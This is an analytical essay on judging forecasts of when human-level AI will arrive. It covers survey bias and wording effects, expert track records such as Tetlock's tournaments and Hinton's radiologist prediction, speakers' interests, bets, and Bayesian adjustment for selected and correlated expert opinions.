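Critics of surveys say that too few people respond, that those who do haven't thought about the subject, and that their answers depend on the wording. Each criticism is partly true, but some are more serious than others.

One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) commented that its 15% response rate invites bias, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that a much less successful survey of similar size got a 4% response rate. Much of this defence concerns the questions about human extinction. It's weaker for timelines, because people excited about the future of AI progress could tell from the invitation that the survey would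 interest them.

Suppose researchers who expected HLMI within 20 years were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, which would be a large bias. They made up half of the respondents in the table above, so their true share of the field would be 0.5/1.5 divided by (0.5/1.5 + 0.5), or 40%. The true median would then be at about the 58th percentile of the respondents instead of the 50th. On a log-normal curve through the table's middle and late answers, that is a wait of about 24 years instead of 20.

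Four years is small compared with the effect of wording. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. Neither version is obviously right, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The effect can be far larger on other topics. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

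Small informal polls may be even less reliable. The economist Robin Hanson asked about ten AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human level in twenty years. They typically answered 5–10%, a rate that implies a wait of around 200 years or more. When AI Impacts later asked its respondents similar questions, in 2023, the median projection was 19 years.

Some survey respondents also seem to have answered hastily. In 2023, 196 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has been invented by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many may also not know how unusual their views are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only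 10% said "a lot", even though their dates were decades apart. LEAP's panelists put in more effort, writing 1.7 million words of explanation over the first three rounds. Their date of 2050 is close to AI Impacts' 2047, so more careful thought doesn't seem to have produced a very different answer, though the two projects asked about different milestones in different years.

The wording problem is a good reason not to treat 2047 or 2050 as precise. It matters less when comparing answers to the same question, as with the move from 2060 to 2047 and the difference between LEAP's experts and the public on long software tasks.

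A quotation has the same weaknesses, but they are more severe. It gives only one person's answer, and the speaker may have thought about the question for years or for a few seconds. The interviewer chose the wording of the question, and often nobody recorded it. A single speaker can still be right when the survey is wrong, but a survey at least lets us see how different wording would have changed the answers.

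## Judging the speaker: expertise, past forecasts and interests

A survey can show that a speaker's predicted date is unusual, but not that it is wrong. Anyone who trusts Hassabis over the median expert, or Ng over Hassabis, needs a reason to think that person forecasts better. People usually point to the speaker's knowledge of AI or to an earlier prediction that came true, and they discount speakers who have something to sell. These are sensible considerations, but they are weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

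### What experts can and can't forecast

Psychologists have studied why experienced people judge well in some lines of work and badly in others. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, summarized that research as a list of task features that affect the quality of judgment, and feedback is among the most important. A weather forecaster gives a chance of rain hundreds of times a year and learns the next day whether it rained. If it rains on only half the days given a 70% chance, the forecaster can see the error and adjust. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2040 has had no such feedback.

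| Experts tend to do well when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | The answer may be decades away |
| The task repeats | The event happens once |
| They can split the problem into parts | Possible, but few speakers do it |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what AGI is and what today's models lack |
| They have tools that help them decide | There are few, and most are new |
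| People expect some errors | They do |

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought that only the last of these clearly favoured AI forecasters. Forecasters now have benchmark scores and measurements of task length to extrapolate, and some enter yearly contests where they can check their answers. They can split the problem up, as Kokotajlo's group does when it forecasts an automated coder separately from AGI. Habits like these are a better reason to trust a speaker than a famous name, although all the feedback so far concerns intermediate steps towards human-level AI.

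AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reaches a milder conclusion. It's too sweeping to say that experts forecast badly, since they can predict the outcome of a chemical reaction and they predicted the Higgs boson. Predicted dates for human-level AI differ by a century or so, so individual dates must often be wrong by decades, but the whole set may still be informative.

Human-level AI might need only "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, or it might need an insight nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people estimate grind fairly well. Bengio's remark about the growing length of AI's tasks relies on grind, so it holds only if AI can reach the level of an employee without a new insight. LeCun and Sutskever think AI can't reach that level without one.

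The timing of insights is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did try, and their median date for AI to solve one was nearly three decades too late. An insight can come early or late, so a speaker who thinks one is missing has reason to give a wider range of dates, but not necessarily later ones.

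AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, which often work or fail within weeks. Sutskever therefore has a great deal of well-tested experience behind his remark that models pass hard tests and then make elementary mistakes, but nothing comparable behind his estimate of five to twenty years. A researcher can deserve a lot of trust about what today's systems lack and rather little about when they will have it.

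### Experts, non-experts and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala are best known for claiming that AI experts' predicted dates are indistinguishable from everyone else's. They took 95 predictions from the original version of the MIRI dataset, reduced each to a single year, and compared the 62 they regarded as expert with the 33 they regarded as non-expert. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the others (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

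Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the finding to one of eight columns about the *method* behind each prediction. Its possible entries included "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant that a prediction rested on unexplained expert judgement, whether the speaker's own or somebody else's. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and the other 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

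An expert who gave reasons could therefore be classed as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. The AGI theorist Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group. Brad Darrach, who wrote the 1970 *Life* article that quoted Minsky, was in the expert group. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were in both, because the collection included several predictions from each and they had explained only some of them.

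Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's actual field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers' forecasts are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, and people outside all these fields expect the longest wait. This removes one argument against expertise but doesn't show that expertise helps, since the gap may only reflect who chooses to work on AGI, and the figures don't show whose dates are right.

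Much of the 2012 paper doesn't depend on the misread column, including its argument from task features and its observation that predictions fifty years apart were common. The predictions still show a mild preference for dates about twenty years ahead, though not among the "others".

Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that current predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not have been in the failed group, however bad it was.

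They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate a life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. The three extra predictions are weak evidence. If the suspicion were right, older people should also predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no relationship with age. So there is little basis for dismissing an elderly researcher's early date as wishful thinking about death.

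### Famous forecasters and lucky ones

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments from 1984 to 2003 to test experts' political judgement. According to his own summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert rated how likely each was.

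Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and they discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't. The experts beat undergraduates but barely did better than if they had given each of the three possible outcomes a one-third chance. Neither more experience nor working on the subject of the question improved their forecasts.

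The experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than their little-known colleagues. Part of the reason may be that journalists prefer a certain kind of thinker. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones, and the foxes forecast better. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs make good television guests, however. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that being diffident is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

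The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock had left out questions experts would consider too easy. Caplan thinks Tetlock showed that experts overreach on controversial questions, not that they know nothing. That defence doesn't cover predictions about AGI, because the subject is highly controversial.

A better reason to be careful in applying the result to AI researchers is that Tetlock's famous experts were often known for commenting on the news, whereas Hinton and Hassabis became famous for research. The link between fame and overconfidence may be weaker among people known for research. Hinton and Bengio also behaved like Tetlock's foxes in 2023, when they cut decades from their estimates after seeing evidence that surprised them.

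A correct prediction that nobody else made is even more impressive than fame, and can be just as misleading. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. According to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), a *Harvard Business Review* interview with Denrell, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) also had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

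One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He said he got the idea from visiting a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to a single signal will predict them often, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. Suppose that 90 careful forecasters and 10 rash ones each make a forecast every year, and that a crash happens once in twenty years. In the year of the crash, 2% of the careful forecasters and 30% of the rash ones predict it. That is about two careful forecasters and three rash ones, so most of those who get the credit are rash, although only a tenth of the whole group is. If each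 rash forecaster also has a 25% chance of predicting a crash in any ordinary year, each will raise about five false alarms over the twenty years, which people tend to forget.

If minimal AGI arrives by 2028, many people will credit Legg with exceptional foresight. His date was unusual when he published it, since the typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey a year or two later gave 2040. But dozens of people had published dates by then, spread over most of this century, so someone was going to look prescient whenever AGI arrived.

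Legg can fairly reply that he didn't make a wild guess. He published a full probability distribution, and had kept to much the same one for years, so we can give him credit for exactly the probability he put on the outcome. His 2011 curve gave about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026, 2027 or 2028. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put 40% between 2022 and 2040, or about 7% on any three of those years if spread evenly. If AGI arrived between 2026 and 2028, Legg would have given the correct period roughly three times as much probability as they did. That would count in his favour, but a decent forecaster could easily get that advantage by luck on a single question.

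### How recent AI forecasts turned out

A record of many scored forecasts is better evidence than one correct forecast, and several groups have published such records for AI. In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP forecasts from late 2025, one of which was out of date almost immediately.

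| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | AI Digest median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Median LEAP expert | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
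| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | AI Digest median | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | AI Digest median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest median | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
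| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | AI Digest median | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

The median LEAP expert had expected the programming score to reach 33% only at the end of 2030. But that result was five problems solved out of fifteen, so one more or fewer would have moved it by almost seven points. The questions also change over time, which may be why Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is so much higher.

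The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving something like a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was excellent, but Denrell and Fang's work suggests that one such success is not a good reason to trust his next date.

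Company leaders have been better forecasters than their reputation suggests. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they said would happen in six months typically took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. By September it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including ones by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. But by its own description the site logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also grades each forecast as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

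Todd has a stake in the result too. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. The scores are easy to check, but he chose which ones to discuss. His conclusion does fit some older results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus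 had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but had overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power.

The LEAP panel's median AGI date of 2050 comes partly from people who thought AI would need five years to reach a programming score that it reached in weeks. That error is some reason to suspect that their AGI dates are also too late, and that Hassabis is closer to the truth than the panel.

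But forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects a much longer wait than Lifland, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are a weaker sign of how close AI is to doing everything people do, so no benchmark result will settle their disagreement. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, and the absence of such effects is what someone with Erdil's view would expect.

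The AI Digest survey allows a more direct test, because respondents also said when they expected HLMI. Half expected it by 2030. These respondents predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Those who gave later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

The answers to all these questions also depend on how fast AI improved during the same year or two. A forecaster who expected rapid progress in 2025 would therefore have done well on most of the questions in the table for a single reason. Similarly, someone who bets on a football team to win each of ten matches in a season, and wins most of the bets, has shown good judgement about only one team.

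In Tetlock's tournaments, people who forecast well over short periods also did better over long ones, according to a book review by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. This supports giving some extra weight to the predictions of good short-term forecasters. But the tournaments lasted less than twenty years, so they could not have tested forecasts of events several decades away.

### Hinton and the radiologists

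In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic reports that he then added, "It might be 10 years", which retellings often omit.

Both periods have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026) adds in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. That shortage doesn't test the forecast, because technologists take the scans and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read them.

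Hinton had treated reading scans as if it were the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody is sure who would be liable if a machine missed a tumour. The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans recalls that he and his co-authors later identified five roles that people would keep, such as choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine.

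In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may have meant the narrower claim all along, but a forecaster shouldn't get full credit for a clarification made nine years later. The clarification also doesn't justify his advice, because today's shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it.

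The episode is a strong reason to doubt Hinton's predictions about jobs, and a weaker reason to doubt his dates for what AI will be able to do. Jobs depend on hospitals, insurers and patients, and he has no special knowledge of these. The episode also suggests that his confidence can be misplaced, although he was far less confident in 2023 when he gave a range for when AI would become smarter than people.

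We also cannot correct his other dates by moving them all in one direction. His date for radiologists was too early, but he later said that around the same time he had thought general-purpose AI was decades further away than he thinks now.

### What speakers stand to gain

The head of an AI company has a motive to predict that human-level AI will arrive soon, because investors, customers and talented staff are easier to attract if the company seems close to building such a valuable technology. That motive has limits, because investors notice missed deadlines, and a leader who says that dangerous machines are two years away may invite regulation.

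People who give late dates have interests too. Ng invests in AI start-ups and teaches people to build products with today's models, and strict rules or public alarm could harm both businesses. LeCun's new company will look like a better investment if language models turn out to be a dead end. A critic who has long called the field overhyped would be embarrassed if AGI arrived, and so would a researcher known for warnings if it didn't.

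Ng has accused the other side of acting on its interests. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were hyping fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post had reached 150 million views, he told Bloomberg TV that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. In its reporting on the posts that followed, The Next Web found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign.

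Large companies might well prefer rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, but that motive can't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who don't run such companies, give similar warnings. The accusation also concerns what companies say about the danger of AI rather than their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

It often helps to look for something the speaker said when the interest was absent or pointed the other way.

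| Speaker | Interest | Dates it favours | Evidence that the interest isn't the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Runs an AI lab | Early | In March 2025 he gave five to ten years, when Amodei was suggesting one or two |
| Legg | Co-founded the same lab | Early | He had settled on 2025 as the likeliest year before the lab existed |
| LeCun | Founded a rival to language models | Late, for language models | He made the same criticisms while Meta employed him and was building them |
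| Hinton | Known for his warnings | Early | Until 2023 he expected a wait of decades |

Legg's case is the clearest. He made his forecast about a decade before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so the company can't have caused it, though the forecast may have been one reason he helped start the company. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so we should expect the leaders of those companies to give early dates even if they are all sincere.

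A statement is informative to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts had looked different. If a chief executive would announce AGI within three years whatever the company's researchers had found, the announcement isn't evidence that AGI is near or that it is far away. Treating an interested speaker's claim as a sign that the opposite is true is therefore as large a mistake as believing every word. Most real statements are somewhat informative, since few executives would ignore their own researchers completely.

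An interest matters most when the speaker gives a date without reasons, because we then have only the speaker's judgement to go on. We can check an argument, and it's no worse for coming from an interested party. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that somebody quite different had made the argument, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. They proposed this test for predictions by non-experts, but it also works well for company leaders. The trend in task length that Bengio pointed out would be just as convincing coming from Amodei. Hassabis's "two to three years" would carry very little weight coming from an archbishop, so its weight comes almost entirely from who Hassabis is and what he has seen inside his lab.

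### What a public bet adds

A bet makes it costly to say something one doesn't believe. It also requires both sides to agree on a definition, a deadline and a judge, which interviews almost never do. Kapor and Kurzweil had to settle the rules of their Turing test before they could bet, so their disagreement is much clearer than the one between Ng and Hassabis.

The odds of a bet give only a minimum or maximum for the probability each side assigns. Someone who risks $1,000 to win $3,000 if AGI arrives by 2030 will make money on average only if the chance is above 25%, but they could take that bet believing the chance is 30% or 90%. An offer to bet at several different odds would narrow the range.

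A small bet doesn't offset a speaker's much larger interest in promoting a forecast. A founder who is raising billions could happily lose $20,000 if the bet brought good publicity, and so could a professional sceptic. For people like them, the main consequence of losing is embarrassment, which they would also face if they made a clearly worded public forecast that turned out to be wrong.

A person who thinks AGI will make everybody rich, or kill everybody, has little use for winnings from a bet that pays out after AGI arrives. A doubter can get around this by paying first, for example by giving the believer $1,000 today in return for $2,000 in ten years if there is still no AGI. To the believer, this is a loan that might never need repaying. But if it does, the interest is about 7% a year, so someone who would have borrowed at that rate anyway could accept the bet without expecting AGI.

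## How much one quotation should change an estimate

Suppose a reader sees a quotation from an AI researcher who expects human-level AI within ten years, and wonders how common that view is. For simplicity, assume that either 60% or 15% of experts hold it, and that the reader thought these two possibilities equally likely before seeing the quotation.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is to multiply the starting odds by a likelihood ratio. Here, the ratio is how many times more probable the quotation is if 60% of experts hold the view than if 15% do. It depends on how the quotation reached the reader.

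### The same remark, found in three ways

Suppose either 60% or 15% of experts expect human-level AI within ten years, and a reader considers the two equally likely. If an expert picked at random says "within ten years", the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. The even odds become 4 to 1, so the reader should be 80% confident that most experts hold the view.

The quotation is weaker evidence if the expert volunteered the remark and experts who expect human-level AI within ten years are twice as likely to speak up as the rest. If 60 of every 100 experts hold that view, they make 75% of the public remarks (120 against 40). If only 15 hold it, they make 26% (30 against 85). The ratio of those two percentages falls to about 2.9, and the reader's confidence falls to 74%.

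Finally, suppose a writer wanted such a remark and went through the opinions of twenty experts to find one. If 60% of experts hold the view, the search is practically certain to succeed. If 15% do, the probability that none of the twenty holds it is 0.85^20, or 3.9%, so the search still succeeds 96.1% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.961, or about 1.04, and the reader should be only 51% confident.

| Experts the writer searched | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that 60% hold the view |
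|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 51% |

The blog post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter had planned to report those three flips however they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance that the coin favours heads is 6%.

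The writer who searched twenty experts could have made the quotation far more useful by reporting how the other nineteen answered. If all nineteen disagreed with the quoted expert, the result would favour the 15% hypothesis by about 400,000 to 1.

Readers usually don't know how a writer found a quotation. A reader who thinks a random choice and a search of twenty are equally likely should average the probabilities of finding the quotation by the two methods, separately for each hypothesis, and then divide one average by the other. The averages are 80% under one hypothesis and 56% under the other, so the ratio is 1.4 and the reader's confidence is 59%. This is closer to the result for a search than for a random choice, because a search nearly always produces the quotation.

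The final estimate also depends on the starting odds. A reader who had seen a good survey might have given the 60% hypothesis only a 10% chance. The three versions of the quotation would raise that to 31%, 24% and just over 10%.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the same coin problem, warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. In the second version of the example, the quotation kept most of its value as evidence even though the early forecasters were twice as likely to speak, which is a strong bias. It became nearly worthless only when somebody searched for such a quotation.

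### From expert opinion to an arrival date

The calculation so far estimates what experts believe. A reader who wants to know when human-level AI will arrive needs a second likelihood ratio, based on the speaker's reliability. This ratio is the probability that the speaker would say "within ten years" if that were true, divided by the probability that they would say it if it were false.

Suppose a researcher would predict human-level AI "within ten years" 50% of the time if that were true and 25% of the time if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the prediction should raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 67%, or from 20% to 33%. If the researcher would say "within ten years" regardless, the ratio is 1 and the quotation shouldn't change anyone's estimate. We have to guess the ratio for real researchers, because human-level AI has never arrived and their records on shorter-term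 questions are only a rough guide.

Nor can a reader simply reuse the 4 from the first step, since most experts could be wrong.

Selection also affects this step. Suppose twenty experts judge independently, each with a ratio of 2. If a writer searches among them for one who says "within ten years", the ratio for that quotation falls to about 1.003. One way to avoid this is to choose whom to follow before knowing what they will say. Someone who has read all of Hassabis's interviews since the start of 2025 would have seen his answer whether it was three years or ten. That reader still has to allow for Hassabis's interests, but not for a writer having selected the quotation.

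### Ten quotations that agree

If one expert with a ratio of 2 takes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, ten who agree take them to 1,024:1 (2^10) only if they make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers, test the same models and talk to one another, so when one is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same direction.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose n experts each estimate a number, their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting these equal gives

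k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so n correlated experts are worth k independent ones. For ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, k is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Experts who agree | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Averaging any number of experts is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. We can think of each expert's error as a private part plus a part that everyone shares. Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared part is half of the variance, so no number of experts can be worth more than two independent ones.

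The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that their errors follow a joint normal distribution, and that the correlation between errors is the same for every pair. None of this is quite true of people who forecast AI. The heads of two AI labs, for example, probably share more errors with each other than either does with an economist. But *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of 1/ρ in a different model, where equally good experts state probabilities instead of estimating a quantity.

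*Tell Me Why* (2025) applies the same discount to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In its model, ten opinions with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 2^1.8 at ρ = 0.5, which is about 3.5 instead of 1,024. A reader who started at even odds should end up at 78%, and more opinions like these could never raise that above 80%.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for human-level AI. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations from earlier studies of 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they measure agreement between experts' judgements, and experts may agree because they are all correct. We can measure how correlated their errors are only if we know the true answers. On recent questions with known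 answers, most AI forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, which suggests that ρ is well above zero. It's also unlikely to be close to 1, since Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

Experts can make the same mistakes without copying one another. In Broomell and Budescu's model, how closely experts agree depends most on the correlation between the clues available to them. Benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete and AI companies' revenue have been rising together. A researcher who relies on benchmarks may therefore reach a similar date to one who relies on revenue. Both will be wrong if these indicators all turn out to be poor guides to human-level AI.

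Agreement among surveys has the same weakness. *A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015) notes that almost all of the surveys that asked for a range of confidence put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. Grace thought this was probably mostly because people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. She still counted the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have shown that the surveys were inaccurate.

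Unanimity is especially misleading when advisers are not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong about once in twenty million questions, but with a correlation of 0.5 it happened about once in 66.

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in a large database at Delft University of Technology. When the experts' judgements were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation also produced better real forecasts than methods that assumed independence.

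Dependence matters much less when the question is what experts believe. If we survey a thousand randomly chosen researchers and they all got their date from the same podcast, we still learn accurately what researchers think, but we don't get a thousand separate reasons to believe the date.

By the same reasoning, one more forecast adds little to a good survey. Suppose we treated Hassabis as another member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 300 experts, and took the panel's 2050 forecast as an average. His October forecast is about 21 years earlier, so including him would move the average by 21/301 of a year, or less than a month. To change an estimate by more than that, a reader needs a reason to think he is more accurate than the panelists or knows something they don't. Broomell and Budescu describe a related older result by Hogarth, that a new expert who thinks differently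 from the group can be more useful than one with a better individual record.

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which people adopt somebody else's opinion without question. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman uses the example of a guru with slavish followers to question whether a novice should side with the larger number of experts. If the followers would believe anything the guru said, the agreement of a thousand of them adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. For example, it can fail when followers are choosy about what they accept. If ten researchers check Hinton's reasoning for mistakes and then adopt his date, their agreement is some evidence for it, because they could have rejected it.

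### Does a change of mind count for more?

Until early 2023, Hinton thought human-level AI was decades away, while Kurzweil had already bet on 2029 in 2002. Many people find Hinton's revised, earlier date more persuasive than Kurzweil's because Hinton used to disagree with it.

One argument for giving converts extra weight is that changing sides suggests they care about the truth. As Lyons, Hasell and colleagues explain in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, people who abandon a public position have to admit a mistake and may lose allies or income. A second argument, which I think is better, is that a changed prediction shows that the person responds to evidence. We can't tell whether that is true of someone who says "soon" year after year whatever happens. Hinton said "decades" when language models were weak and something much shorter when they were strong.

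But a forecaster's estimate may also stay the same because they foresaw recent progress. Someone who expected capable language models by 2023 had no reason to change their estimate for human-level AI when those models appeared. Someone who changed their estimate because the models surprised them has already made at least one mistaken forecast.

People sometimes change their minds without much new information. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote after the release of GPT-4 that he had expected language models to improve fast, but he still felt a gut-level surprise when he tried the new ones. He was writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the same can happen with predicted dates for human-level AI. Someone who changes their estimate because a machine suddenly feels real may only be catching up with evidence they already had.

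Carlsmith also points out that consistent beliefs limit how often large revisions should happen. People should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability of an event will later double. By the same rule, a researcher who gives human-level AI within some fixed period a 10% chance should see at most a 20% chance of ever raising that to 50%. When many researchers make such a jump at once, either something surprising happened or their earlier probabilities were too low. It would also be a mistake to expect researchers' estimates to keep moving earlier, because if Hinton, for example, could predict that he would shorten his estimate again next year, he should shorten it now.

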